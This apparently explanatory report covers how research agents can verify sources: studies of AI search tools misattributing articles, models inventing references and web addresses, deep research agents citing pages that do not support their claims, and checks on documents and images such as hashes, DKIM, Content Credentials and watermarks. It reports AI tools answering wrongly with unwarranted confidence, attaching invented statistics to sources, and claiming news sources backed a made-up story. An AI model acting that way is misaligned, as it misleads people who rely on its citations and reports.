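Even the method that Zhao and colleagues used can fail this way. If a title was missing from their databases, they accepted it as real when Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented work would therefore pass if enough authors had copied the citation. This makes their count of invented references too low, which suits a study that aims to be conservative, but an agent checking a single reference needs a stricter rule. The AI judge in *CiteAudit* rejects a reference if the only evidence for it is another paper's bibliography, and requires a separate record of publication.

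### What writing style can show

When a text has no name on it, an analyst can compare its style with that of known authors. Programs measure habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use "of" or "but", and calculate which candidate comes closest. In 2013 the *Sunday Times* had a tip that J. K. Rowling had written a crime novel under the name Robert Galbraith. The computer scientist Patrick Juola compared the book with novels by Rowling and three other writers and found Rowling the most consistent match. Rowling then admitted to writing it.

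Comparing writing styles can only rank the candidates an analyst chooses. If the real author isn't among them, someone else will come first. The method also works best with long samples of the same kind of writing, so a 300-word news report that an editor has revised is usually a poor subject. An imitator or a language model can also copy a style. An agent can therefore use style to support an attribution it has other reasons to make, but style can't show who first stated a claim.

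### The Tow Center's test of AI search tools

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to the article it came from. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, describes the test. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied one excerpt from each article. They ran 1,600 queries, giving every excerpt to eight tools and asking for the article's headline, publisher, publication date and web address.

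Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers had chosen only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. This guaranteed Google a perfect score, so the test can't show how much better Google would do on excerpts in general.

The tools also rarely signaled uncertainty. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered.

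Some tools found the right article but cited a copy of it. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, although its developer had a partnership with the paper. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News version of one of the paper's articles. An agent that can't open the original may have no better option than a copy. It should then credit *USA Today* in the sentence and make clear that the link goes to Yahoo's version.

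The researchers asked for each article's date but graded only the article, publisher and address, so the results don't show how well the tools dated the articles. They also ran each query once, and the same tool might answer differently the next time.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on current systems. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) looks at an earlier step, whether a chatbot searches at all. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT answered that it hadn't happened. Two days after the attack, the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR concludes that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search. If a chatbot answers from memory, it has no page to trace the claim to.

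Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, later tested only whether cited web addresses exist. They checked the addresses that ten systems cited in answers to research questions, and counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine had no copy of it. By that definition, two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search.

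The higher rate comes from only one of the two agents. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its 11,309 addresses. OpenAI's invented 3.5% of its 4,121, which is below the average for ordinary search. So the study doesn't show that deep research makes a system invent addresses.

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that has gone offline counts as invented if the Internet Archive never captured it. As more news sites block the Archive, more dead links will look invented. When an agent finds a dead link with an archived copy, it can cite the copy.

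### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

Most newer systems cite working links, but the linked page may not support the claim. Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models as research agents. A program matched each sentence in the models' reports with its citations and checked whether the links worked. A language model judged whether each linked page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

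For the 11 frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score and GPT-5 Mini the worst. A reader who clicks a link will therefore usually reach a page about the right subject, and may not notice that the cited fact isn't there.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of cited facts that the judge found supported.

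| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by about 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with a drop of only about nine points from 10 to 100 calls. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each depth, and the scores at two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude.

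The main comparison may also have tested each model on only 30 of the 130 research queries the paper describes. That would explain why the share of queries for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%.

Long pages are another possible problem. When judging relevance, the AI judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper mentions no limit for the fact check, but a fact counts as unsupported if the judge can't find it. If the same limit applied, a correct citation to page 40 of a long report would have failed.

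The way the program assigned citations could also have lowered the scores. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the agent hadn't meant to support with that source. The judge also compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. If agents write more such sentences when they search more, part of the decline comes from the measurement method. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

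These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but unsupported citations are probably still common, since a study with a different method also found many.

### Where the errors enter

In a deep research system with several agents, an unsupported sentence in the final report could have gone wrong at any stage. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find out where. They compare what an agent wrote with the material it received, and assume that this material was correct. For each sentence, a language model goes through these steps:

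1. It extracts every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent left the sentence uncited.
4. It keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these aren't enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

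Suppose one agent's notes cite the town's website for the mayor's figure of two metres and the river authority for the gauge reading of 1.4 metres. The writing agent puts both figures into one sentence but cites only the website. The sentence has insufficient citations, but it isn't a hallucination, because it matches the notes.

To trace an error, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. They first test the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. If it made an error, they stop. Otherwise they move back to the agent that supplied the passage and repeat the test, until they find an error or reach the original web page.

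They applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences needing a citation that had adequate support | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors in the final report traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Sampled orchestrator sentences with an error | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Sampled researcher sentences with an error | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |

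The 84.7% figure is for Nvidia's AI-Q system. About 70% of its orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and the other 30% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout, mostly failed by inventing facts. Its orchestrator often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

Most of the final errors were traced to AI-Q's orchestrator, even though the researcher, the agent that writes notes from the search results, made errors more than twice as often. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the final report, and partly because of the order of the tests. If the researcher invents a fact and attaches a citation to it, and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the trace stops at the orchestrator's error and misses the invented fact. About 140 of the 200 errors traced to the orchestrator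 were citation errors, and some of them may hide an earlier mistake of this kind. The 84.7% is therefore better read as the share of errors that a check of the last step would catch than as the share that began there.

The AI judge is also imperfect. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels exactly matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

A cited page can fully support a claim and still be a copy. If an agent cites the news portal for the claim that the water in Eastmere reached two metres, the portal's page supports the claim, so neither study's method would detect a problem. To catch this, a test would need a record of which page is the original, as the Tow Center's test had.

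### Invented references

A reference can also name a work that doesn't exist. Naser, and Xu and colleagues, asked models to supply references and counted how many they could find no match for. Xu and colleagues also looked for invented references in papers that people had posted or published, as did Zhao and colleagues, and İlter in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
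|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | References that 13 models wrote on request | 14.2% to 94.9% |
| Naser | References that ten models wrote on request | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and computer security papers from 2025 with at least one invalid reference | 1.61% |
| Zhao and colleagues | References in four large collections of papers, August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% |
| İlter | References in 50 survey papers about language models | 0.14% |

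The rates are much lower in papers, mainly because most references there come from people or databases, and authors remove some of the invented ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers added to the four collections in 2025 contain about 147,000 invented references. They measured how many references had no match before language models came into wide use, treated that as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to the models. The estimate also assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

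When models are asked for references, how often they invent them depends heavily on the question. All ten of Naser's models invented more references when asked for recent works than when asked for foundational ones. Naser also had another model search the web for 75 of the references counted as invented, and it found that eight were real works the databases had missed.

When at least three of Naser's models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, presumably because models seldom invent the same title. However, the models aren't fully independent, since they learn from much of the same text. Several of them could name the same invented work if many papers cite it.

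Onweller and colleagues attached the name *CiteAudit* to the wrong numbers. *CiteAudit* measures how well tools find faulty references. Its real-world test has 467 faulty references and 2,889 correct ones. GPT-5.2 caught 366 of the faulty ones but also rejected 1,379 of the correct ones. Yuan and colleagues' system caught 444 and wrongly rejected 149. Yuan and colleagues built the test around reported cases and count a real work with a wrong author or venue as faulty, so the share of faulty references in the test doesn't measure how often references are invented.

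Even the better system would raise mostly false alarms where invented references are rare. Among 10,000 references, at İlter's rate of 0.14%, it would catch about 13 of the 14 invented ones and wrongly flag about 515 others. Its flags would be more useful on references that a model wrote from memory, because a much larger share of those are invented. In either case, the agent should search for the cited work before concluding that it doesn't exist.

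The first version of İlter's study wrongly reported that 17% of references in the 50 survey papers could not be traced. A reader's question prompted İlter to check the program that had extracted the references from PDF files. It had run the identifiers together with the text after them, so real references looked invented, and it had found no references at all in 16 of the papers. For the new version, İlter extracted the references from the papers' source files instead and found 13 invented ones among 9,012.

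Nine of the 13 references mix details of real works with false ones, which makes them hard for an agent to catch. One cites a real paper about a method called Self-Refine and gives its correct number on the preprint server arXiv, but has a made-up list of authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. An agent that only tested the link would reach a real paper on the right topic and accept the reference. An automated comparison of author names flagged two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

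The opposite error, a correct title with a wrong identifier, is also common. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models, when they cited real works, got the title right most often and the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, least often. An agent can avoid both errors by copying the title, authors, venue and identifier from the publisher's record rather than from its own memory or another paper's bibliography.

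## Checking that a document or image is genuine

Suppose the agent in the Eastmere case finds a scanned letter on a residents' website. It has the river authority's letterhead and the date 15 October 2026, and it gives the previous day's peak as 1.4 metres. The figure matches the authority's gauge record, but the agent still has to check that the authority wrote the letter before citing it as the authority's statement.

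### Identity and integrity

Archivists judge whether a record is genuine by its identity and its integrity. Its identity consists of the facts that distinguish it from every other record: who made it, for whom, when, in what form, and for what act, such as answering a complaint or granting a permit. For its integrity, archivists want unbroken custody, meaning that the office that made the record kept it or passed it directly to an archive. They also want a note of every change, so converting a letter to PDF is acceptable if someone recorded the conversion.

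The agent can test the letter's identity by checking whether the official who signed it held that post in October 2026 and whether the reference number fits the authority's other letters. Its integrity is harder to test, because nobody knows who scanned the letter or how the website got it. A copy on the authority's own website would mostly solve this problem.

### Documentary form and the Donation of Constantine

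Diplomatics is the study of the form of official documents. The French monk Jean Mabillon set out its methods in 1681, after another scholar had questioned the charters on which some monasteries based their rights. Mabillon compared doubtful charters with ones of secure origin, looking at the writing material, script, seals, officials' titles, and the set phrases an office used to open, date and close its documents.

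An agent can compare the Eastmere letter with others from the authority's website in the same way. A different letterhead or date format is a reason to look further, though offices change their templates and staff sometimes ignore them. A forger can copy the published letters, so even a perfect match doesn't prove the letter is genuine.

An anachronism is usually much stronger evidence. The most famous example is the Donation of Constantine, supposedly a fourth-century decree in which the emperor Constantine gave the pope authority over Rome and the western empire. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla correctly argued that it was a forgery. His argument also suited his employer, King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope at the time.

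Some of Valla's evidence was about vocabulary. The decree lists "satraps" among Rome's dignitaries, but satraps were governors in the Persian empire, and Valla knew of no Roman text of the period that gave Roman officials that title. The decree also contradicts its own date, because it names Constantinople as one of the great seats of the Church, but in a later passage Constantine is still planning to build a city there.

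A single late word might have come from a copyist who modernised an old text. The reference to Constantinople is harder to explain that way, and Valla had many more examples. Historians now generally date the forgery to the eighth or ninth century, but Valla didn't need to know its date or its author to show that Constantine hadn't issued the decree.

If the Eastmere letter thanked residents for coming to a meeting on 2 November, the agent could reject the date of 15 October for the same reason. It couldn't yet rule out the authority as the author, because an official might have typed the wrong date.

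### The record to keep for each source

A later reader can repeat these checks only if the agent kept what it saw. The Berkeley Protocol lists eight things to save when collecting an online item. An agent can turn the list into a standard record:

| Item | What the agent should keep | Why it may matter later |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The address it requested and any address it was redirected to | Identifies the page |
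| Source code | The page's code as the server sent it | Contains dates, credits and links that the page may not display |
| Full-page image | A screenshot with the date and time | Preserves the page's appearance |
| Embedded files | The photograph or video itself | Allows comparison with other copies |
| Metadata | Upload time, post number, account number, location tag | Helps to date and attribute the item |
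| Context | Caption, comments, photo credit, the uploader's name and profile | Explains what the item was supposed to show |
| Collection data | Name and version of the agent and its tools, network address, any account used, time from a synchronised clock | Shows who collected the item and how |
| Hash | A separate code for each saved file | Reveals later changes to the file |

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley describe the first three items as the minimum for evidence in court, but accept a screenshot or PDF for internal work. An agent could similarly keep the full record for the sources behind its main conclusions, and only the address, text and retrieval time for the rest.

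Ordinary software should fill in this record, because the language model could mistype an address or make up a hash. If a tool returns only extracted text, the software should note in the record that the source code and images were unavailable.

The Protocol also recommends keeping an untouched evidentiary copy and doing all analysis on a separate working copy. An agent should therefore crop the flood photograph or convert it to greyscale only on a duplicate, and log the change. The log is part of the chain of custody, the dated record of who held an item and what they did to it. When several agents work together, the log should include each handover, for instance from the agent that downloaded the photograph to the one that described it in its notes.

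### What a hash proves

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, called a hash. If two files have the same hash from a secure function, they are, for practical purposes, identical. Older functions such as MD5 are no longer safe for this check, because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

A hash can reveal only changes made to a file after someone computes the hash. If the agent hashes the *Courier*'s copy of the flood photograph on 20 November 2026, it can later show that its file hasn't changed since that day. The hash is no evidence of who took the photograph, when they took it, or whether the *Courier* cropped it in 2020. A mismatch shows only that two files differ, which a social media platform's routine compression can cause.

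Anyone who can replace the saved file can probably replace a hash in the same folder, so a second party should keep a copy of the hash. If that party also records when it received the hash, the record shows that the file existed by then.

Hashing is a poor way to check that an archived web page is unchanged. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (PLOS ONE), Aturban, Klein and colleagues took 16,627 pages from 17 archives and downloaded each one 39 times over 442 days, starting in November 2017. Each time, they computed one hash for the page and all its embedded files. An archived page is supposed to stay the same, but 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, and about 16% produced a new one every time.

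The archives' stored files may not have changed. The public usually can't download those files or their hashes, so the researchers had to hash each page as the archive's software assembled it for display. One page had a script that picked one of three banner images at random. Another page was missing an image on the first visit. That visit prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the image from the live web, and it was there the next day, so viewing an archived page can change it. A spam-protection service rewrote any page with an email address each time someone downloaded it.

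Aturban and colleagues had already tried to exclude the archives' own banners and rewritten links. Their data end in January 2019, and archives have since updated their software, but pages that rely on scripts probably still cause this problem. An agent shouldn't treat a changed hash on an archived page as a sign of tampering. It should compare the passage or picture it needs, and hash the individual files it saves.

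### What the signature on an email proves

A digital signature can show who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it. The signer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Most email already carries such signatures under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).

Suppose a resident publishes an email from the river authority with the reading of 1.4 metres. DKIM works as follows:

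1. When an official sends the email, the authority's mail server computes a hash of the body, including any attachments.
2. The server adds a line to the email's header with this hash, the authority's domain name, and a list of the header fields it is about to sign. The list must include the sender's address and usually includes the subject and date.
3. The server signs those fields and the new line with its private key.
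4. To check the email, a program recomputes the hash of the body, looks up the public key in the internet's domain name system, and tests the signature.

If the signature is valid, a server with the authority's private key signed this text, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature identifies the domain rather than the person, so an email sent by an intruder from the official's account would also have a valid signature. The date usually comes from the sender's computer, and the server may sign it even if it is wrong. The signature also doesn't show who received the email or that the river peaked at 1.4 metres.

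The agent has to check which domain signed the email, because a forger can register a similar domain and validly sign messages from it. It also has to check how much of the email the signature covers. An optional setting lets a server sign only the first part of the body, and anyone can add text after that part without breaking the signature.

An email can fail a signature check without being forged, since some mailing lists add a footer to each message, which changes the body. If the email is old, the signer may have replaced its keys and removed the old public key, in which case the agent needs a trustworthy saved copy of that key. If the private key has leaked, or someone has worked it out from a public key that was too short, someone other than the signer could have produced the signature. The agent also needs the original message file with its full headers, because a screenshot has no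 signature to check.

### Content Credentials

For pictures, video and audio, the closest equivalent is Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the unit of the standard as a manifest, which is a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, and Adobe's software and several AI image generators now add manifests too. For a photograph, the process works like this:

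1. The camera writes statements about how it made the picture and computes a hash of the image data.
2. It puts both in a manifest and signs it. A certificate identifies the signer, which is often a company.
3. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.
4. A checking program tests the signature, recomputes the hash, and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers.

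A manifest can fail this check for harmless reasons. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running tally by a standards body for the news industry, counts changed image data separately from expired certificates and signers missing from its trust list. It notes that missing signers are often legitimate companies, and that image data usually changes because a website compresses it automatically.

A valid manifest also doesn't prove that a file is authentic. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, the standard guarantees only that a checker can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to other parts, and the standard's designers didn't intend it to determine authenticity. Someone can also generate a picture with AI and export it from an editing program that leaves the AI out of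 the manifest. The signature would be valid, but the omission would create a false impression.

An agent should also ignore the Content Credentials logo unless it can check the manifest, because anyone can paste the logo onto a picture (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026).

### Photographs signed by the camera sensor

Cameras that use Content Credentials generally process a picture before they sign it, so someone who has broken into the device could replace the picture before it is signed. In September 2026, Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). In this mode, the camera sensor signs its raw data before the rest of the phone can touch it. Apple's servers later check that signature, turn the data into a viewable picture, and add Apple's own signature.

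The system also establishes the earliest and latest times the photograph could have been taken. The phone requests a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After someone takes a picture, the phone requests another. Apple guarantees that the picture was taken between the two timestamps. The range would presumably be much wider if the phone had been offline for a weekend.

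This is better evidence of a date than ordinary metadata, but it doesn't show that the scene was what it seemed. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports software developers' objection that someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026), who worked on guidelines for C2PA, calls the approach the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. But Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. For now the question will seldom come up, because only two phone models have the feature and their owners have to turn it on.

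### Invisible watermarks

A file stores Content Credentials alongside the picture data, so a program can remove them without changing the picture. An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, because the AI generator adds it by slightly changing the pixels as it produces the image. People can't see the pattern of changes, but a matching detector can find it. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the best-known system, SynthID, which Google DeepMind designed to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots.

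Google opened a public SynthID detector in October 2026. It finds watermarks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). Google has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023. A positive result doesn't distinguish an AI-generated picture from a real photograph edited with AI.

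A negative result may mean that the picture is a real photograph, that it comes from an AI tool that doesn't use SynthID, or that heavy editing has damaged the mark. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, also reports that the detector can very rarely find a mark in a file that never had one.

Google tested a version of SynthID for partner companies. The detector found 99.72% of the marks after the most damaging edits tested, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while the next best method found 83.37%. Nobody outside Google appears to have confirmed those figures, and they may not hold for the public website. Other companies' marks can be much easier to lose. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own AI-made images after they were cropped.

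The website's terms are also a problem for research agents. Users have to sign in and keep to a daily limit, and Google bars bulk checking by software. Developers who want an agent to check every picture will need another method.

### What is left after an upload

When a platform strips a picture's metadata, it usually removes the manifest too. A checking program then finds no credentials, just as it would for a picture that never had any. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots and most upload routes remove credentials.

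A watermark or an image fingerprint can sometimes recover a missing manifest, if someone has stored a copy elsewhere. The watermark can contain a pointer to that copy, while a fingerprint lets a program search for the matching original image. Either method can fail, and even the best fingerprints miss some altered copies of an image.

Some AI-made files carry only one signal of their origin. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, checked a set of test files before uploading them. An image from ChatGPT had both Content Credentials and a SynthID mark. A video from OpenAI's Sora 2 model, made through the company's tool for developers, had Content Credentials but no SynthID mark and no visible watermark. If a platform stripped the credentials from that video, none of those signals would remain.

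Content Credentials are also still very rare on the open web. By July 2026, IPTC's programs had found manifests on 15 (0.22%) of the 6,845 images they had fetched, mostly from news sites. Thirteen manifests were valid, one was on an image that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of which is a camera maker. The count doesn't show whether the other images never had credentials or had lost them.

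Published tests of social media have mostly measured whether platforms label AI-made content. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

This happens partly because companies write and read different kinds of metadata. According to IPTC, Meta's generator puts its notice of AI use in ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn doesn't read. OpenAI and Google put theirs in C2PA manifests, which Instagram doesn't seem to read. Pinterest read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's more complex ones.

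These percentages don't measure how often the credentials survive, because a platform can read a manifest, display a label and then strip the manifest from the copy it serves, or keep the manifest without displaying a label. An agent should treat a platform's label as some evidence of AI use, and the lack of one as almost no evidence against it.

### Chatbots as detectors of AI-made media

An agent with no manifest or watermark to check may try to judge a picture by looking at it. Several chatbots did this badly in tests about a year ago. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used Sora to make 20 videos of false news stories. They removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, then asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated.

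| Chatbot | Failed without the visible watermark | Failed with it | Said it couldn't detect AI-made content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The chatbots relied heavily on the visible logo, and even that sometimes misled them. Grok attributed one video with the Sora logo to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Gemini told the testers that news sources supported a made-up story about an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old.

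NewsGuard's test counted a refusal to answer as a failure. This scoring makes sense if the user wants to know whether a video is fake, but a research agent that can't tell should decline to give a verdict. The test also included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-made would have got a perfect score.

In *AI's blind spot*, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) report similar mistakes with pictures that circulated online. A fabricated picture appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode identified it as authentic, but fact-checkers at the news agency AFP traced it to a web developer who had made it with Google's own image generator. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also identified a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as authentic, though someone had made it with Gemini.

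A model has no record of the pictures that it or its company's other models have made, so it needs a separate tool to recognise them by their watermark. When NewsGuard gave Gemini five images from Google's Nano Banana Pro generator, without their visible marks, Gemini identified all five. Google says Gemini's verification tool uses SynthID to check for the watermark. Google now also offers SynthID checks in its search engine and the Chrome browser, so its products may no longer make the mistake AFP found, at least with Google's own images.

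Newer models are better at judging from appearance whether an image is genuine. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares people with 19 models from June and July 2026, using 70 real portraits and 140 AI-made counterparts. Each model first saw four labelled examples. The best models were more accurate than the young adults, but their confidence was less well calibrated.

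When the researchers changed the four examples, about a quarter of the verdicts on individual pictures changed. A model can do well on average even though its answer about a single picture depends on which examples it was given. The AI-made portraits were also a year old by the time of the test, and the result may not apply to videos or news photographs. An agent could at least repeat the question with different examples and treat the result as inconclusive if the answer changes.

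### Specialised detectors

Some programs only look for traces that image generators leave in a picture. Their accuracy depends strongly on which generator made the picture. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five existing detectors on nine recent generators. The detectors' average scores ranged from 61.9% to 87.1%. The weakest, NPR, scored 96.6% on one set of images from GPT-4o and 50.0%, no better than guessing, on another set from the same model. Even the best, ARA, ranged from 68.4% to 97.0%.

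Suppose a detector correctly classifies 87% of AI-made pictures and 87% of real ones, and 5 of every 100 pictures an agent checks are AI-made. The detector would flag about 4 of the 5 AI-made pictures and about 12 of the 95 real ones, so only about 26% of its flags would be correct.

A watermark match would be much stronger evidence. If half of the AI-made pictures carried SynthID and the rates from Google's test held, about 96% of matches would be correct. But a picture without a match would still have a 2.6% chance of being AI-made, down from 5% before the check.

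An agent can therefore use a detector's flag as a reason to look for the original file or an older copy, but shouldn't call a picture fake because of it. A clean result doesn't confirm the caption either, since even an ideal detector would pass the Eastmere flood photograph.

### What follows from each check

| Check | If it passes | If it fails | If there is nothing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary form | The document fits its supposed author and date, though a careful forgery would too | An anachronism disproves the date or reveals a later change; a small difference needs an explanation | Look for comparable documents of secure origin |
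| Chain of custody | Known people held the item and recorded what they did to it | Someone may have changed or swapped the item | Normal for online material; look for a copy from the item's maker |
| Hash | The file is the same as the one someone hashed earlier | The files differ, perhaps only because of compression | Compare the content directly and hash the file from now on |
| DKIM signature | A server with the domain's private key signed this text | Someone changed the email, perhaps only by adding a footer, or the key is wrong | Ask for the original message file |
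| Content Credentials | The signer made these statements about the file, and nobody has changed the protected parts | The image data changed, the certificate expired, or the signer isn't on the trust list | No conclusion, since nearly all pictures online lack them |
| Apple Reference Image | An iPhone sensor captured this image between two known times | Don't rely on the signature or its time limits | No conclusion, since few cameras have the feature |
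| AI watermark | If the detector finds a mark, a participating company's AI tool probably made or edited the file | If it finds no mark, the file may still be AI-made | Without access to a detector, look for credentials and older copies |
| Chatbot or specialised detector | A verdict of "real" is weak evidence that the picture is a photograph | A verdict of "AI-made" is a reason to look for the original | Little is lost; rely on the other checks |

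## Detecting genuine images with false captions

Recontextualised media are genuine images or footage presented with a false date, place, event or source. Researchers also call them miscaptioned or out-of-context media. The Eastmere flood photograph became an example when the agent dated it to October 2026.

A program that examines only the pixels can't detect a false caption. For Hale's photograph, the caption "High Street, 9 February 2020" is accurate and the caption "High Street, 14 October 2026" is false. The pixels are the same in both cases, so the program has to give the same result. An agent needs information from outside the picture to tell which caption is accurate.

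Retrieval-augmented models are most likely to detect a false caption when a reverse image search finds an older copy of the image with a reliable caption and the model compares the two versions in detail. They tend to miss it when the search finds only reports about the event the caption describes, pages that repeat the caption, or nothing. Several chatbots have also failed because they searched for a description of the picture instead of the picture itself.

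### Comparing the new caption with an older one

An agent can check a caption in four steps:

1. List what the caption states or implies about the date, place, event and people.
2. Search by image, using several still frames for a video, and trace the picture back to its earliest known caption.
3. Compare the two captions on every point in the list.
4. Judge whether any difference makes the new caption false or misleading.

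The list should cover the agent's own words as well as the printed caption. In Eastmere, the false date was in the agent's sentence, not in the *Courier*'s caption.

| | Agent's sentence | Hale's post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 October 2026 | 9 February 2020 | Contradiction |
| Place | High Street, Eastmere | High Street, Eastmere | Match |
| Event | The flood of October 2026 | The flood of February 2020 | Contradiction |
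| People | None | None | Nothing to compare |

One contradiction on an important point is enough to reject a caption. Ni (2026) explains in *SAFE-MR* that to accept one, the agent needs evidence for every important point and for the link between the picture and the event. Ni gives the example of a real aerial image of flooding with an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A news report that City A flooded that year may be true, but it doesn't show where or when the picture was taken. The record of the Japanese mapping authority that took the photographs shows that they were taken in Mabi, Japan, in July 2018.

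False dates are often easier to refute than false places. If a picture was online in 2020, it can't show a flood in 2026, whatever the older caption says. When two captions name different places, the agent has to work out which one to believe, for example by comparing the picture with street-level images. Searching for earlier copies is also weak against a caption that makes a new picture look old, because failing to find a copy from the claimed year proves little.

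Comparing the people in images can go wrong because the tools misidentify them or give no answer. In 2025 Indicator found that Google Lens often limited its results for pictures of people. Google's AI Mode answered more readily, but misidentified the former Univision anchor Jorge Ramos as CNN's Anderson Cooper. A name in an older caption is usually better evidence than a model's guess from a face.

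The last step requires some judgement because news organisations often use archive pictures. *XFacta* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that some posts from reputable outlets had images from unrelated events. It counted these posts as accurate because nobody meant to mislead, although its detector flagged some as fake. A research agent should care less about intent. If a newspaper illustrates a story about flood insurance with Hale's photograph, the story may be fine, but the agent still can't cite the picture as evidence of how high the water rose last month.

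### The first benchmarks and their shortcut

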